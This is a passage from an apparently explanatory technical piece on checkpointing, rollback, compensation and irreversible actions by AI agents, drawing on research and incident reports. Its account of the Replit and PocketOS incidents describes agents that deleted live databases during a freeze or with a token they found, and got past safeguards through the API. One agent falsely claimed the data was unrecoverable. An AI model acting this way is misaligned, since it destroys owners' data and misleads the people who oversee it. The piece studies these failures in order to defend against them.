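| Notes and memory | Later sessions don't inherit the false belief | The current conversation may still contain it |
| Files | The conversion script returns to its earlier version | The new table still has the wrong dates |
| Database | The original column returns | The agent still believes the times are in UTC |
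| Whole machine | Files, running programs and any local database return | A conversation stored elsewhere still contains the false belief |

A partial restore can also cause new errors. Suppose the agent had converted the times in place instead of writing a new table. If the harness then restored the conversation but not the database, the agent would have no record of the conversion and might subtract six hours a second time.

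Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested the effect of partial restores. Their system records the conversation and the workspace files at each call to the model. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint, writes a note about what it has learned, and resumes from there with the note in its context. GPT-5.4 attempted 82 engineering tasks with different versions of the system:

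| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Restores files and conversation, keeps the note | 87.8% |
| Restores files only, keeps the note | 65.9% |
| Has no rewind at all | 62.2% |
| Restores files and conversation, drops the note | 51.2% |
| Restores conversation only, keeps the note | 43.9% |

An agent that rewound its conversation but not its files did much worse than one that couldn't rewind, probably because it no longer knew about changes that were still on disk. An agent that rewound without the note also did worse than one that couldn't rewind, presumably because it forgot its failed attempt and repeated it.

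AgentRewind restores only the workspace folder, and it skips files with secrets and the `.git` folder, which holds a project's version history. It presumably can't undo a rewrite of that history. Tools such as CRIU can save running programs, and DeltaBox saves both files and running programs in the isolated environments where agents often work.

An agent that runs for months has more to restore. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts memory, permissions, credentials, open commitments and triggers for future actions as part of its state. The authors surveyed 435 works and found more research on storing and retrieving such state than on recovering it.

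### Errors that show at once

Programs that run for days on supercomputers face the same choice about how often to save. Frequent saves take time, while rare ones put more work at risk. J. W. Young published a simple approximation in 1974, which J. T. Daly later refined. Let C be the time a save takes, M the mean time between errors, and T the working time between saves. If an error shows at once, as a crash does, then:

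- overhead = C/T + T/(2M)

C/T is the cost of saving. An error strikes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys about T/2 of work, and this happens once every M minutes. The total is smallest when the two costs are equal:

- best interval = √(2CM)

If a save takes 2 minutes and errors come every 300 minutes on average, the best interval is about 35 minutes and the overhead is 12%.

### Errors that only a check reveals

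Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, extended the formula to hidden errors by adding a check before every save. If the state passes, the program saves it. If it fails, the program returns to the previous checkpoint. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive the result for a check that takes time V:

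- overhead = (C + V)/T + T/M
- best interval = √((C + V)M)

Each error now wastes a whole interval instead of half, because even an error in the first minute stays hidden until the check at the end. With V = 4 minutes, and C and M as before, the best interval is about 42 minutes. Replacing C with C + V in Young's formula would give 60 minutes, which is too long.

The table shows the overhead at other intervals:

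| Interval | Saving and checking | Lost work | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60% | 3% | 63% |
| 21 minutes | 29% | 7% | 36% |
| 42 minutes | 14% | 14% | 28% |
| 85 minutes | 7% | 28% | 35% |
| 180 minutes | 3% | 60% | 63% |

A rough estimate of M is good enough because the best interval depends on the square root of M. An estimate four times too high only doubles the interval, and halving or doubling the best interval adds only seven or eight percentage points.

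If a check is much quicker than a save, it makes sense to check more often than you save. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues show that two extra checks in each interval reduce the overhead whenever a check takes less than a third as long as a save. With a nine-minute save, a one-minute check and the same M, the overhead falls from 37% to 33%.

Agents often face the opposite case, since copying a few changed files may take seconds while a serious check takes minutes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analysed schedules with several saves for each check. After a failed check, the program tests its older checkpoints until it finds a good one. In one example, with 6-second saves and 100-second checks, checking at every third save was best. The gain was small, though, because testing each older checkpoint requires another check.

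When saves take almost no time (C near zero), the formula mainly determines how often to check. With V still 4 minutes, it gives an interval of about 35 minutes between checks.

### Keeping older checkpoints

If a check misses a mistake, the harness saves the corrupted state as if it were good. A harness that keeps only its latest checkpoint then has no correct copy left. To recover, the harness needs to keep at least one checkpoint from before the mistake until the mistake is found.

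Aupy and colleagues calculated the risk of losing every correct checkpoint at some point during a ten-day supercomputer job with an error about every nine hours. They assumed that each error surfaced without a separate check, after about 18 minutes on average, and that the machine kept its last three checkpoints. When each save took ten minutes, the best interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and the risk was about 1 in 2,600.

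With saves ten times faster, the best interval fell to less than 35 minutes, and the risk rose to about one half because three checkpoints covered a much shorter period. Spacing the checkpoints about 111 minutes apart reduced the risk to 1 in 10,000 but raised the overhead from about 10% to 15%. A developer who makes saves faster should therefore keep more checkpoints.

According to Aupy and colleagues, regular checks remove this risk entirely, but that is true only if the checks catch every mistake. If a check misses 20% of mistakes at random, only 0.8% get past it three times in a row, so keeping a few older checkpoints gives good protection. Repeating a check doesn't help with a kind of mistake it can't detect, such as the one the tests missed in the migration. That mistake surfaces only with the March invoices, so a useful checkpoint has to be 28 days old.

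Saving a checkpoint every 42 minutes for 28 days and keeping them all would mean storing 960 copies. Aupy and colleagues suggest keeping some older checkpoints instead of only the most recent ones. For example, 24 hourly copies and 30 daily ones would cover the whole period with 54 copies.

Restoring the billing system from a copy made on 3 March would also erase four weeks of correct changes. The staff would do better to take only the original column from the copy and recalculate the dates. An old checkpoint can be useful for recovering lost information even when nobody wants to go back to it.

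### How well the formula fits agents

M is hard to estimate for an agent. In the terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, 5.3% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, which implies a new error about once every 19 steps. If a save and a check together take as long as one step, the best interval is about four steps and the overhead is 46%. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because some of those errors are harmless and the agent repairs others itself.

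Agents' errors also cluster. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe similar bursts of failures on supercomputers, where researchers have designed schedules with a separate interval for bad periods. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, adjust the interval between reviews of an agent. A reviewing model reads the run and, if it lets the agent continue, rates the urgency of the next review from 0 to 1:

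- next interval = shortest + (1 − urgency) × (longest − shortest)

If the interval between reviews can range from 5 to 25 steps, for example, an urgency of 0.75 would schedule the next review after 10 steps. The shorter interval depends on the reviewer noticing a problem, which is unlikely when every step looks correct.

Young's formula also assumes that every save takes the same time. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) leaves open whether the formula is accurate for programs that create new tasks as they run, and an agent's work is at least as irregular as the work of those programs.

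The most important difference comes after the restore. A random memory error rarely recurs when a computer repeats the work, but an agent that rereads the same text may well misread it again. Let ρ be the chance that the agent repeats its mistake on each new attempt. One mistake then costs 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ) intervals on average, so:

- overhead = (C + V)/T + T/(M(1 − ρ))

| Chance of repeating the mistake (ρ) | Best interval | Overhead |
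|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 minutes | 28% |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 40% |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 63% |

These figures are rough, but they show how quickly repeated mistakes reduce the benefit of checkpoints. If the agent always repeats the mistake, no checkpoint interval helps.

### How many real failures a restore would repair

Wang and colleagues had Claude judge whether returning the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough to fix each of their 95 failed runs. Claude judged that it would have fixed 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the mistake. In the other four, the mistake had spread to state that the agent shared with others.

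When a managing agent had garbled the question, for example, restoring a team member to the start of its work would have made it answer the wrong question again. A restore might be useful once someone had corrected the question.

When Claude listed the controls that would have reached each mistake, it named checkpoints in only one run, which seems to conflict with the 35. It probably left them out of the other runs because a checkpoint can't detect a mistake, so another control has to trigger the restore.

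The figure of 35 is untested, like Claude's other judgments about these runs. The sample also provides little evidence about damage to files and databases, because 92 of the runs changed nothing in a shared or outside system. Restoring a checkpoint might well repair a larger share of failures in terminal work, where an agent can delete files it needs later.

### What has to change after a restore

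If restoring a checkpoint also resets the agent's memory, the agent forgets the failure and is likely to make the same choice again. But if it keeps all of its notes, it may believe things that the restore has made false. Yu and colleagues therefore store some knowledge outside the checkpoints, including the objective, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. The agent's current state comes only from the restored checkpoint.

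After the migration returns to step 6, the settings file still gives local time, but the original column is no longer gone. An agent that still believed the column was gone might waste many steps trying to rebuild a column it already has.

The agent must also go back far enough. Yu and colleagues aim for the latest checkpoint that does not contain the cause of the failure, to preserve as much good work as possible. If the agent thinks the problem is the missing column, it will return to step 11, just before the deletion, which restores the column but keeps the false belief about the time zone. Only an agent that suspects the conversion will go back to step 6. The diagnosis and the note usually come from a language model reading the same run, so they can easily repeat the original misunderstanding.

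### Experiments with rollback

Zhuang and colleagues built their 82 tasks from existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which the agent doesn't see in full. When it submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that the work doesn't meet. A run ends when the agent succeeds or fails the same requirement five times in a row. The researchers ran each strategy three times:

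| After a failed submission, the agent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continues, with a judge model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Starts again with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Can rewind to any checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

More than half of GPT-5.4's gain came from starting again with notes, which requires only a copy of the original workspace. Unlike starting again, rewinding lets the agent keep its good work. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. The agent repaired the library but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images.

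The agent that continued made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent that started again recovered the files each time but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 attempts met every requirement. The agent with checkpoints returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, changed the setting and finished the task.

The most direct evidence comes from 50 failed runs that the researchers copied and resumed in two ways, with the same conversation, files and account of the failure. Agents that could only continue recovered 4 of the runs, and those that could rewind recovered 15. Since both groups resumed from the same state, differences in how the runs began can't explain the gap. Even with rewinding, 35 of the 50 runs still failed.

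Rewinding helped more on tasks where the continuing agent had taken many steps. Zhuang and colleagues take this as a sign that rewinding is especially useful in long tasks. But an agent that gets stuck also takes more steps, so the long tasks probably include more of the runs that most need a rewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain over continuing was smaller. Rewinding scored 83.1%, continuing 78.7%, and starting again 70.8%. The gap between rewinding and continuing is about four tasks out of 89.

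All of these agents had a program that reliably reported errors in their work. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind depends on outside checks to identify stalled work. The migration agent would have had no reason to rewind, because its tests passed. These experiments therefore show how well an agent can recover from errors it knows about, which is easier than recovering from hidden ones.

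Yu and colleagues reduce this dependence with a reviewer that reads the run at intervals, even if the agent notices nothing. They report average success across three benchmarks up to 6.57 percentage points higher than with the methods they compared it against. They also prove that the best possible result with their method is at least as good as with more restricted ones. This follows from having more options, but it doesn't mean the reviewer will choose well among them.

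Some recovery benchmarks start several runs from the same checkpoint and test whether the runs agree on the best next action, rather than measuring success directly. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that if every action fails, they all tie for best and the runs appear to agree. An agent choosing between actions that succeed 90% and 80% of the time gets the same distribution of winners as one whose actions succeed 20% and 10% of the time. They recommend reporting success rates alongside agreement, which requires no extra data.

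## Actions that cannot be undone

A checkpoint can restore only what the harness controls. If a company has already emailed its March invoices, restoring the billing database won't remove them from customers' inboxes. The harm from a mistake that surfaces late therefore depends on what the agent has done outside its own workspace and whether anyone can still reverse it.

### Degrees of reversibility

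Some actions can be reversed exactly, such as deleting a file that is still in the recycle bin. Others can only be offset by a new action, with some loss, such as refunding a payment. Some can't be remedied, such as disclosing confidential information in an email that someone has already read.

The same action can become harder to reverse as time passes:

| Action | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
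| Deleting a file | The owner restores it from the recycle bin | The bin and the backups have expired, and no copy remains |
| Making a payment | The sender cancels it before the bank processes it | The recipient has to agree to a refund, and may have spent the money |
| Sending an email | The mail program holds it for a few seconds, and the sender stops it | The sender can only send a correction |
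| Publishing a software package | The publisher withdraws it before anyone downloads it | Other people's programs already contain it, and each owner has to update |

How hard an action is to undo depends partly on how much time has passed, but also on how far its effects have spread. A package that nobody has downloaded after a year is easier to withdraw than one that thousands of people installed in the first hour. Access matters too, since a backup is useless to an owner who can't reach it or doesn't know it exists.

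Suppose the company in the invented migration of customer records has a 90-day backup of the original call times. If staff notice the wrong dates on 30 March, they can recalculate them and no customer is affected. If they notice on 2 April, after sending invoices that leave out some calls, they have to send a second bill, which customers who have since closed their accounts may never pay.

### How common irreversible actions are

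*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated how often agents take irreversible actions, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by Anthropic customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

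At a rate of 0.8% per call, a run of 30 calls would have a 21% chance of including at least one irreversible call, and a run of 200 would have an 80% chance, if the calls were independent. The true figures are probably lower, because irreversible calls presumably cluster in agents whose job is to send messages or make payments.

The 0.8% figure is rough because Claude labelled each call separately and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Viewed on its own, a command to delete a folder may look harmless even when the folder holds the only copy of something. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to reverse, so irreversible actions could be more common in other kinds of work. Most irreversible actions are intended, unlike the needless damage in the earlier audit of unsafe actions.

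In their survey of long-running agents, Ding and colleagues found that 269 of the 435 works dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback. Those 27 include systems that revert a stored fact or compensate for a half-finished task. Ding and colleagues consider it almost certain that fewer than 27 can undo an outside effect such as a payment. Agents in use may still be able to reverse some actions, since many of the databases and payment services they use have their own ways to do so.

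### Sagas and compensation

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga, a method for tasks that are too long to treat as a single all-or-nothing change. A saga divides the task into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

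Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted the method to teams of agents. Their main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings:

- T₁: flight to Berlin
- T₂: hotel in Berlin
- T₃: train to Cologne
- T₄: hotel in Cologne
- T₅: flight home

Each booking T has a cancellation C. If the hotel in Cologne is full, T₄ fails, and the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁ to cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. Reverse order is safer because later bookings often depend on earlier ones. If the system cancelled that flight first and then crashed, the traveller would still have a hotel room in a city they couldn't reach.

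An agent can't cancel a booking if it has lost the confirmation number. SagaLLM therefore keeps confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation rules and deadlines outside the model's context. It also records which bookings depend on which, so after a cancellation the agents need to replan only the affected part of the trip.

Chang and Geng describe a compensated saga as returning the system to its original state, but their own example allows for cancellation fees. If the flight costs $200 to cancel, the train $60 and the hotel nothing, the traveller ends up with no trip and $260 less. If the Cologne hotel has a 20% chance of being full, the expected loss is $52. Booking that hotel first would reduce the loss to zero, because there would be nothing to cancel. It usually makes sense to start with the steps that are likely to fail or free to cancel, and to leave the irreversible ones until last.

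A compensation can fail too. Suppose the train is already cancelled when the Berlin hotel's website stops responding. The system can try again later if repeating the cancellation has no further effect, such as a second refund. If the hotel refuses because the deadline has passed, trying again won't help, and the system needs to record which bookings remain and ask a person what to do. Finding another hotel in Cologne may then be cheaper than abandoning the trip.

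Other people can also act on a saga's results before it finishes. If an agent publishes a price list at step 2 and withdraws it at step 6, customers may have placed orders in between. The original plan doesn't include cancelling those orders, so somebody has to think of it.

The evidence for SagaLLM comes mainly from scheduling puzzles that involve no real bookings. In one, a family must eat dinner together at six although one member's plane is three hours late. Claude 3.7, working alone, broke the stated rules by producing a new schedule that left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM stored each person's position and the rules outside the context, then replanned from those records. This is stronger evidence for keeping good records than for compensation.

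A saga also starts compensating only after a check or an error message shows a failure. Every step of the migration appeared to succeed, so no compensation would have started before the invoices. By then, some cancellation deadlines might have passed.

### Payments repeated after a restore

Restoring a checkpoint can make an agent repeat an irreversible action. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The agent creates a unique reference number and makes the payment. A later step crashes, and the harness returns the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent no longer has any record of paying, but the bank has already moved the money.

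The agent therefore writes a new payment request with a new reference number. Banks and other services often detect duplicates by comparing these numbers. The new number doesn't match the earlier one, so the bank treats the request as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000.

This protection assumes that a program sends exactly the same request when it retries. Language models often don't, even at settings meant to make their output predictable, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 runs where it was restored from a checkpoint and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The checkpoint always came just before the payment, so the tests show that the problem can occur but don't measure how often it would in practice.

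The contrast with ordinary software is a little overstated here, since a conventional program that created a new random reference after each restore would also pay twice. Careful programmers avoid this by saving the reference before sending the request. A harness can do the same for an agent by creating the reference itself, perhaps from the invoice number, and storing it where a restore won't erase it. If the bank identifies requests by reference alone, it would then recognise the second request as a duplicate even if the agent worded it differently.

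Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which they had not yet built. The harness would keep a permanent log of irreversible actions, and after a restore a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same purpose as a logged one, the harness would return the old result instead of sending the request again. If it differed in substance, for instance by naming another recipient, the harness would block it, show the earlier log entry, and allow the request only as part of an explicitly declared new branch of the run. The model could mistake a new action for a repeat, or a repeat for a new action, because two intended payments of $500 to Bob look much like one payment and a duplicate.

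Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of unwanted side effects from tool calls in all of them, including duplicate emails and repeated charges. Google warns in its framework's documentation that rewinding a session can't undo effects outside the session.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted his live database during a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

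The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback anyway, and it worked, as he wrote in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback would reverse database changes.

A false statement about recovery can do as much damage as the deletion. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started again from nothing, he would have lost data that was recoverable. An agent's opinion on whether a restore will work is therefore weak evidence. The owner should read the documentation and test a restore, ideally on a spare copy before an emergency.

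The agent had been working on the development version of the software but could also reach the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company was automatically separating development from live data, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent could only plan.

The second case involved PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* sets out his account. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding program Cursor, found mismatched credentials during a routine task and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway.

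The agent made the deletion with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also be used to delete live data. The agent assumed the deletion would affect only the test version and did not check.

Accounts of the backups differ slightly. Crane said Railway kept them on the same volume, so the deletion destroyed them too. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

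For more than 30 hours before that, Crane did not know whether recovery was possible. A copy existed, but he couldn't see it or restore it himself, and his customers had cars to rent out. A backup that only the hosting company can reach protects against permanent loss much better than against a long interruption.

Whether a deletion is permanent can also depend on who answers the request for help. About two weeks earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether any backup was usable, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Yet Abdelwahab says Railway keeps disaster backups even for customers who haven't set up their own, so a copy of that volume may well have existed too.

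*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

### Keeping late discovery affordable

People noticed the Replit and PocketOS deletions quickly, and Crane found the PocketOS one within ten minutes. Railway has since changed its software, announcing on 1 May that volumes deleted through its programming interface would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through its website already did (Railway, 2026). That would have been ample for PocketOS but not for the migration mistake, which took 28 days to surface.

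Several other arrangements can leave more time:

| Arrangement | How it works | Effect in the migration | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The agent lists its changes without making them | Staff could see a call from 1 March listed under 28 February | Somebody has to read the list |
| Staged changes | Nothing takes effect until a person applies it | Staff could refuse to delete the original column | The agent may have to wait |
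| Delayed deletion | The system erases data only after a set period | The column survives if the period is longer than 28 days | Storage |
| Separate backup | The agent has no permission to delete the copy | The original times survive whatever the agent does | Storage, and loss of later changes |
| Side-by-side migration | The old system keeps running until real use has tested the new one | The two systems produce different March invoices | Running two systems |

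Safeguards such as staged changes and delayed deletion have to cover every route to the data. Railway already had both on its website in April 2026, but an AI agent bypassed them by sending its command directly to the API.

Delayed deletion can also recover newer data than a backup can. A nightly backup is on average 12 hours old when something goes wrong, so a car-rental company that restored from one would lose about half a day of bookings. Delayed deletion keeps everything up to the moment of the delete command, which AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) gives as an advantage of recovering a deleted volume directly. But if an agent fills a table with wrong values and never deletes it, the recycle bin is empty, and only a backup from before the error can help.

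A side-by-side migration would work best for the time-zone mistake. The company would copy its records into the new billing system, keep the old one running, and send every new call to both. On 31 March each system would prepare the invoices, and staff would compare the two sets before sending any. The comparison would reveal the missing calls, and the old system would still have the right times. The company would schedule the old database for deletion only after the invoices matched.

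This works because the old system calculates the invoices without the agent's assumption. It is expensive, though, because the company has to run both systems for at least a month. An error in copying new calls between them could also create differences of its own. One billing cycle doesn't test everything, since a mistake in the annual tax report might not surface until the following year.

Storing the original data is often cheap compared with losing it. Suppose the original column costs $2 a day to keep, there is a 1% chance that a serious mistake will show up in the first invoices, and the company would lose $40,000 without the original times. Keeping the column for 28 days costs $56 and avoids an expected loss of $400. A 14-day period would save $28 but give no protection against this mistake, because the column would be deleted before the invoices went out. A retention period should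 therefore run past the first real use of the data, even if the software suggests a shorter one.

Keeping old data has other drawbacks. Customers may have a legal right to have their records erased. Delayed deletion doesn't free space straight away, so it would not have helped the agent that deleted an experiment because its disk was full. Such an agent might look for a more drastic command. People can also mistake the delay for a failed command. One Railway customer, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, saw deleted volumes still on the list and kept repeating the deletion.

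Approving an agent's actions takes a person's attention. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving them all would take more than eight hours. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, only about eight of those calls would be irreversible, and approving just those would take four minutes. A person who has to approve 1,000 requests is also much more likely to stop reading them.

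Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, are consistent with this kind of fatigue. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. This approach is reasonable when an agent goes off course gradually, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

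Requiring approval only for irreversible actions depends on recognising them reliably, and the agent's own judgment isn't reliable enough. The PocketOS agent treated the data it was deleting as test data, so it might well have classed the command as safe. The harness or the hosting service should decide which actions need approval, based on the command and the data it would affect. The approval request also has to make clear what that data is. Crane might have approved the deletion of a volume identified only by a string of letters and numbers, but he would probably have refused if it had been labelled as his company's live database.
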